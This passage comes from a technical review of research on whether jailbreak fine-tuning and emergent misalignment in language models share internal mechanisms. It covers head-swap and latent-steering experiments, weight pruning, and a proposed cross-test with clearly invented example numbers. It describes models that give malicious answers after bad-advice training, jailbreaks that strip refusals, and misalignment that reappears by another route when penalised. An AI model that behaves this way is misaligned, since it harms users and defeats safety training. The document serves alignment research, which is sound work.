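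The result so far could arise because some heads strongly influence layer 23 after almost any fine-tuning. Haseeb and Tahir don't report which heads would rank highest in a model trained on good advice. Moving an activation towards $v$ also doesn't necessarily affect the answers, since $v$ may partly represent content or style.

To test the effect on behaviour, they then replaced the outputs of each misaligned model's five selected heads with those of the starting model while the misaligned model wrote its answers. Both models processed the same text at every step, so differences between the models' answers could not account for the effect. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the selected set.

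| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | With the five selected heads restored | With random heads restored (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In each model, the selected heads reduced misalignment more than any of the ten random sets did, and the answers did not become less coherent. The random sets served as a control because disturbing these layers at all might have made the models behave better. This seemed to happen a little in the medical model, where the selected heads reduced misalignment by only 10.6 percentage points more than the random average (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20.2).

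The heads are evidently only part of the mechanism. On ten other prompts, putting all five fine-tuned heads into the starting model reproduced about 22% of the medical model's movement along its direction, and about half for the other two models. Restoring the heads also helped least in the medical model.

These tests show that heads in the same places contribute to misalignment in all three models, but the heads could still be doing different things. Haseeb and Tahir therefore swapped the three common heads between models. They used fixed pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and measured a model's preference $S$ as the average log probability per token of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. The share of the heads' effect that a donor model restores is

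$$\frac{S_{\text{donor's heads}} - S_{\text{starting heads}}}{S_{\text{own heads}} - S_{\text{starting heads}}}$$

In the financial model, the average preference was 0.013 with its own heads and −0.107 with the starting model's. With the sports model's heads it was 0.004, which restores about 93% of the difference:

$$\frac{0.004 + 0.107}{0.013 + 0.107} \approx 0.93$$

The medical model's heads restored only 58% by the same calculation. When Haseeb and Tahir instead averaged the shares restored for each prompt, the six possible swaps restored between 59% and 119%. So the heads are at least partly interchangeable, which is better evidence that they share a function than their matching positions are.

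The swaps would be more convincing with a harmless donor. Haseeb and Tahir trained a fourth model on good medical advice, and restoring the medical model's five selected heads in it hardly changed its preferences. But they didn't put its heads into the misaligned models. If its heads had also restored most of the effect, the heads would carry something common to fine-tuning on advice rather than something specific to bad advice.

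The test set is also small. The main replacement experiment and the swaps used the same nine prompts, and sampling 16 answers to each doesn't make up for the lack of variety. All three models gave more misaligned answers to these prompts than to a broader set of 168, so the heads may matter less on other prompts. The fixed answers came from the medical model, which may have affected the swaps. Each kind of data had only one training run.

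Fine-tuning had not removed refusals from any of the models, which is the main gap for a comparison with jailbreaks. The three shared heads could be specific to emergent misalignment, or they could pass on a change that jailbreak fine-tuning also makes. Their location alone doesn't show which, because a head's output also changes when earlier layers alter its input.

### Sufficiency, necessity and natural use

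A component is sufficient for a behaviour if switching the component on produces the behaviour in a model that lacks it. A component is necessary if removing it stops the behaviour in a model that has it. A model naturally uses a component if the component helps produce the behaviour when nobody intervenes. The claim that jailbreaking and emergent misalignment share a mechanism means that both fine-tuned models naturally use that mechanism. Tests of sufficiency and necessity support this claim only indirectly.

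Steering a starting model tests whether an internal change is sufficient to produce a behavior. Steering with OpenAI's latent #10 produces misalignment, and steering with *Delta-Crosscoder*'s refusal latent produces refusal. These results say less about fine-tuning if the push is much larger than the change fine-tuning makes. In their main screening test, Ustaomeroglu and Qu pushed the starting model by 0.7 times the typical length of an activation, or about 10 units, at every token. They treated latents as especially promising if their average activation had changed by as little as 0.042. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the average includes many tokens on which a latent is silent and the dictionary may use a different scale, but the push was probably still far larger than the change from fine-tuning.

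An intervention can also work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example of this by Makelov and colleagues, which a calculation can illustrate. Suppose that an activation has three numbers, that the first doesn't affect later layers, and that the model gives a malicious answer when the second and third add up to 1 or more. The activation is $(0, 0, 0)$ in the starting model and $(2, 0, 1)$ in the misaligned one. The misaligned model's malicious answer therefore comes entirely from the third number.

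A researcher who doesn't know this tests the direction

$$v = \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The misaligned model's activation has a component of $\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, and the starting model's has none. Patching that component into the starting model gives $(1, 1, 0)$, and the model becomes malicious. Removing it from the misaligned model gives $(1, -1, 1)$, and the malice disappears. The direction passes both tests, although neither model normally uses the second number, which is zero in both. The models differ along $v$ because their first numbers differ, but the interventions affect behavior by changing the second number.

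The researcher could detect the error by restoring each number separately, or by checking whether the edited activations resemble any that the models produce on their own. Replacing a head's complete output, as Haseeb and Tahir did, lowers the risk because the starting model produces that output on the same text. Some risk remains because the patched model combines a few of the starting model's heads with fine-tuned layers.

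Tests of necessity can also give false negatives. If either of two latents is enough to cause a behaviour, removing just one changes nothing, even though the model uses both. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs of something similar. Misalignment dropped sharply when they penalised 13 latents instead of 10, but penalising only the three extra latents had little effect. If jailbreak fine-tuning and bad-advice fine-tuning shared only a few of these latents, ablating those few might do nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that they were irrelevant.

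Even a reliable effect may not be what the component's name suggests. Tiwari and colleagues removed truth-related latents from a model they had told to answer incorrectly, and 90 of 800 answers changed. The intervention had mainly biased the model towards answering "False", since 86 of the 90 changes were from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, whereas removing latents that controlled deception might have made the model more honest. Similarly, an intervention that restores refusals in a jailbroken model might only make it refuse more of everything, so researchers should also test it on harmless requests.

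Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments with their method, BLOCK-EM, show that whether particular latents are necessary for misalignment can depend on how long training lasts. Penalising their 20 latents prevented most of the misalignment during one pass through the financial data. After a second pass with a fairly strong penalty, about 32% of answers to the test questions were misaligned, although the penalty term stayed close to zero. A new search of the same layer found 20 latents with roughly 60% of the original set's steering effect, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

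The simplest explanation is that the original latents were the easiest route to misalignment, and that training produced it by another route when the penalty blocked the first. However, Ustaomeroglu and Qu calculated the penalty on the financial training answers, so their result doesn't show whether the original latents' activations stayed low on the unrelated test questions. They did show that the misalignment still depended on layer 20 or earlier, since no misaligned answers remained when they replaced layer 20's activation with the starting model's at each token of the answer.

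The amount of training could therefore affect whether a jailbroken model and a misaligned one seem to share a mechanism. They might depend on the same latents after a short run and different ones after a longer run, even if their behaviour hardly changed in between.

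## How a direct comparison on one starting model would work

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have fine-tuned one starting model both ways and compared the internal changes. The closest experiment is by Orgad and colleagues, who removed weights that a model uses to comply with harmful requests and then tried to make it emergently misaligned.

### Half of a cross-test

To find those weights, they collected harmful answers from a jailbroken version of the model and gave each weight $W$ the score

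$$I = W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

averaged over the answers, where $L$ is the loss on an answer. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about $-I$. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −2 scores −1, so zeroing it would raise the loss by about 1, which means that the weight helps to produce the harmful answers. They zeroed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks. This removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 out of 8 billion), but the models then complied far less with harmful requests, even under strong jailbreaks.

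Orgad and colleagues then fine-tuned the pruned models on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. The pruning reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and much less than removing weights selected using the bad advice itself. They conclude that harmful compliance and emergent misalignment are distinct problems.

This is some evidence against a single common mechanism, but it is far from conclusive. The removed weights help a model write harmful answers, whereas jailbreak fine-tuning may mostly disable refusal, and the weights for harmful answers and for refusal had almost no overlap. Training the pruned models on 30 harmful examples also brought back much of their harmful compliance, so training on bad advice might rebuild what the pruning had removed. A fuller test would also remove the weights behind emergent misalignment and check whether jailbreak fine-tuning still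 works.

### One starting model and four datasets

A full comparison could use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already has public dictionaries of 131,072 latents. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used these dictionaries, and others for three more models, to study fine-tuning on bad medical, legal and security advice. In Llama, the changes related to misalignment were clearest at layer 11. Orgad and colleagues located the same model's refusal mechanism in layers 11 to 15. A dictionary at layer 11 alone would miss most of that mechanism, so the comparison should also use the one at layer 15.

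The starting model would have four kinds of fine-tuning, all on one subject, such as medicine:

| | Good answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | Benign control | Emergent misalignment |
| Harmful requests | Refusal training | Jailbreak |

The two fine-tunes in the top row use the same questions and differ only in their answers. Domingues and colleagues have such matched controls for twelve of their thirteen datasets. Medicine is a sensible subject because good and bad advice have very different effects. Vetter and colleagues found that Llama gave misaligned answers 22.9% of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice and 0.4% after good advice. Insecure code would be a riskier choice. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on it, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, slightly fewer than after fine-tuning on the same code with an educational purpose.

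A matched control is harder to build for the jailbroken model. The good answer to a harmful request is usually a refusal, but a control trained on refusals would refuse more than the starting model, so comparing the jailbroken model with it would exaggerate what the jailbreak changed. The benign control is a better baseline, although it may also refuse slightly less often than the starting model.

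All the answers should have the same format and come from the same writer. Li and colleagues found that rewriting bad advice as code greatly changed the resulting misalignment direction. Authorship may matter too. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not produce coherent misalignment. Fine-tuning on requests and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents produced it in up to 10.8% of the models' answers. If people wrote the jailbreak data and a model wrote the bad advice, some of the internal differences could come from that difference in authorship.

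The same amount of training may not affect both models equally. Ten examples can be enough for a jailbreak, while the usual bad-advice datasets contain thousands. After thousands of examples, the jailbroken model may have changed in many ways unrelated to refusal. The researchers should therefore save copies during training and compare the models twice, once after equal training and once when each failure first appears.

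Every model would then read the same conversations, with equal numbers of answers written by the starting, jailbroken and misaligned models. The researchers would calculate each latent's change separately for harmful and harmless prompts. If they pooled the prompts into one score, a latent could appear on both lists because it had changed on harmful requests in the jailbroken model and on harmless requests in the misaligned model.

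### How much overlap to expect

Suppose the researchers take the 100 latents that changed most in each model. If every latent were equally likely to be selected, the two lists would share on average

$$\frac{100 \times 100}{131{,}072} \approx 0.08$$

latents, or 2.5 if only 4,000 latents are ever active. In Vetter and colleagues' models, between 7% and 27% of latents changed at all. In this dictionary that would be about 9,200 to 35,400 latents, for an expected overlap of 1.1 to 0.3.

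None of these figures is a good baseline, because some latents change much more readily than others. If latent $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being in the first list and $q_i$ of being in the second, and the two selections are independent, the expected overlap is

$$\sum_i p_i\, q_i$$

Here is an invented case. Of the 4,000 active latents, 200 concern tone, length and layout, and each has a 40% chance of being in the top 100 after any fine-tuning. The other 3,800 share the remaining 20 places. The expected overlap is then

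$$200 \times 0.4^2 + 3{,}800 \times \left(\frac{20}{3{,}800}\right)^2 \approx 32$$

Two models could share 32 latents in this way without sharing any harmful change. That overlap would still look like overwhelming evidence of a shared harmful change, because the baseline is only 2.5.

Nadaf's results are an example of this problem. The persona subspaces from four domains overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces would, but subspaces for writing style overlapped even more (0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for persona). The 657-fold overlap therefore doesn't show that persona is special. Nadaf's better evidence is that about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

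The benign control measures how much overlap fine-tuning causes by itself. These numbers are also invented:

| Models compared | Latents shared by the two top-100 lists |
|---|---|
| Jailbroken and misaligned | 38 |
| Jailbroken and benign | 33 |
| Misaligned and benign | 31 |
| Two jailbroken models with different seeds | 62 |
| Two misaligned models with different seeds | 66 |

A seed sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. The jailbroken and misaligned models share 38 latents, but each shares about 32 with the benign control, so only about six need a further explanation. Even two models with the same failure share only about 64, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100. On a scale from the benign baseline to that ceiling, the overlap is

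$$\frac{38 - 32}{64 - 32} \approx 0.19$$

which would suggest a small common part.

The choice of control affects how strict this test is. Orgad and colleagues found that the weights selected for different kinds of bad advice overlapped more with one another than with the weights for trivia questions. Trivia differs from bad advice in format as well as harmfulness, so good advice would be a stricter control.

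### Sign, rank and seeds

The overlap count doesn't show whether a latent became more or less active. In all four of Vetter and colleagues' models, latents for refusal and safety were less active after bad advice than after good advice, as one would expect from a jailbreak. But the refusal latent in *Delta-Crosscoder* probably became stronger. The researchers should therefore count latents that moved the same way in both models separately from those that moved in opposite directions.

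Rank correlation uses the signed changes of all the active latents and so doesn't depend on a cutoff at 100. It needs the benign control too. Let $\rho_{JM}$ be the correlation between the jailbroken and misaligned models, and $\rho_{JB}$ and $\rho_{MB}$ their correlations with the benign one. The partial correlation estimates what is left after accounting for the benign changes:

$$\frac{\rho_{JM} - \rho_{JB}\,\rho_{MB}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{JB}^2)(1 - \rho_{MB}^2)}}$$

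With invented values of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.65, this is only 0.08, so ordinary fine-tuning would explain nearly all of the apparent similarity. Haseeb and Tahir found rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.60 between the attention heads of their three misaligned models. A correlation of 0.5 between a jailbroken and a misaligned model would fall in that range, but without a benign model nobody could tell how much of it was specific to harmful training.

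A simpler approach is to subtract the benign model's activations before ranking the latents, as Vetter and colleagues did. This works well for one kind of fine-tuning but can create a false correlation between two. Suppose the changes $J$, $M$ and $B$ in the three models are unrelated and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\text{corr}(J - B,\; M - B) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

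because the same $B$ appears in both differences. Using separately trained benign models for the two subtractions would avoid this.

The comparison needs several seeds because the failures can vary from seed to seed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models from four families with two seeds each, and counted emergent misalignment as consistent only if it was significant with both. Internal changes may vary less. When OpenAI's work was partially replicated on Llama and Qwen, a quick check with three seeds found that the changed latents were fairly stable.

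Even three seeds are too few for a convincing test. To check whether the jailbroken models resemble the misaligned ones more than the benign ones, the researchers could shuffle the labels "misaligned" and "benign" and count how often the shuffled labels give a difference at least as large as the real one. With three models of each kind, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. With five of each, there are 252 ways, and the minimum is about 0.004.

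### The causal cross-test

After finding the latents that changed most in each model, the researchers would reverse those changes in the other model. Let $S$ be a list of latents, $f_i^F$ a latent's activation in the fine-tuned model and $f_i^S$ its activation in the starting model on the same text. The intervention is

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in S} \left(f_i^S - f_i^F\right) d_i$$

A villain latent that has risen from 0 to 3 goes back down, and a refusal latent that has fallen from 6 to 1 goes back up. In the cross-test, $S$ comes from one fine-tuned model and $h$ from the other.

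Restoring a latent does nothing if the second model never changed it. This is a major advantage over steering with a fixed strength, which can bring back refusals even if fine-tuning never altered the refusal direction.

The researchers should also screen each list by restoring its latents in the model it came from, because a large change in a latent is a poor sign that it matters. In Vetter and colleagues' study, most of the 200 latents that rose or fell most had no evident connection with alignment, and a latent's rank did not predict its steering effect. Screening for latents that can induce misalignment isn't enough either, since suppressing the strongest ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce misalignment.

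A second cross-test, with the benign model's list, would show how much any such edit helps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of the misaligned model's answers are misaligned. Restoring the benign list reduces this to 27%, the jailbreak list to 21% and the model's own list to 6%. The share of the specific effect that transfers is

$$\frac{27 - 21}{27 - 6} \approx 0.29$$

Both models need both behavioural tests, and each test needs its own way of handling refusals. Refusing a harmful request is the safe outcome, but refusing a harmless question can hide misalignment. If a model gives malicious answers to 20 of 100 harmless questions, and an intervention makes it refuse 50 of those 100 at random, about 10 malicious answers remain. The rate falls from 20% to 10% of all responses, but it is still about 20% of the questions the model answers. Domingues and colleagues therefore exclude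 refusals when they score behaviours such as deception, and keep them when they score dangerous content.

These are the main results that the different accounts predict:

| Account | Jailbroken model, with the misaligned model's latents restored | Misaligned model, with the jailbroken model's latents restored |
|---|---|---|
| Common mechanism | Refusals return about as fully as with its own list | Malicious answers fall about as far as with its own list |
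| Separate mechanisms | No more refusals return than with the benign list | Malicious answers fall no further than with the benign list |
| Partial overlap | Some refusals return | Malicious answers fall somewhat |
| One-way: misalignment includes the jailbreak's change and adds a persona | Refusals return almost fully | Any lost refusals return, but malicious answers to harmless questions remain |
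| One-way: malice needs a change that jailbreaks also make, but a jailbreak can work without it | Few refusals return | Malicious answers fall |

In the second one-way case, the jailbroken model has two changes, either of which alone would stop it from refusing. Restoring the misaligned model's list reverses only one of them.

### Results that would remain ambiguous

A strong effect in both directions could come from something more general than a common safety mechanism. Vetter and colleagues increased a Llama latent for the assistant's statements about its role, and misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical advice fell from 22.9% to 1.7%. If both kinds of fine-tuning lowered a latent like this, restoring it might repair both models by bringing back the usual assistant persona. Testing the same list on a model with an unrelated undesirable behavior would help check this. If that model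 improved just as much, the latent would probably be a general corrective.

The cross-test could also succeed when the two lists barely overlap. The misaligned model's latents may have changed in the jailbroken model as well, but not enough to rank in its top 100. Orgad and colleagues found something similar with weights. The set of weights for refusing harmful requests had little overlap with the set for explaining why they are harmful, yet removing the refusal weights made the explanations worse. This result would be some evidence of a connection between the two failures, but the connection might only be that one mechanism feeds into the other.

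The misaligned model may have no lost refusals to restore, as with Haseeb and Tahir's three models. The test could then show whether the jailbreak latents contribute to its malicious answers, but it couldn't distinguish separate mechanisms from the first one-way case. An intervention might also worsen the model's behaviour, as happened when Li and colleagues removed one misaligned model's direction from another. Worse behaviour would be evidence for separate mechanisms only if restoring comparable random latents left the behaviour unchanged.

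If neither cross-test has an effect, the two kinds of fine-tuning may work through separate mechanisms, or the method may be too weak to detect a common one. The dictionary may have missed the important directions, or other latents in the models may serve the same function. The researchers would therefore need to show that the method finds a common mechanism when there is one. Nadaf ran this kind of check on a different question, confirming that his method detected an artificial flat direction before he concluded that the model's loss had no unusually flat ones.

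The simplest check is whether lists of latents transfer between seeds. A list from one jailbroken model should restore refusals in another, and a list from one misaligned model should reduce malice in another. A harder check is to fine-tune a fifth model on a mixture of the jailbreak and bad-advice data. If this model shows both failures, restoring the latents on the jailbreak list should bring back at least some of its refusals, and restoring those on the misalignment list should reduce its malicious answers. If the method fails on this model, then finding no connection between the original two kinds of fine-tuning would be very weak evidence that none exists.

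The behavioural tests also have to be large enough. Haseeb and Tahir's main experiment had 144 answers per condition. If 30% of answers are misaligned, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two conditions is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{144}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points, so a real fall of five points would usually go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to three points takes about 1,800 answers per condition, and more if many of them respond to the same few prompts.
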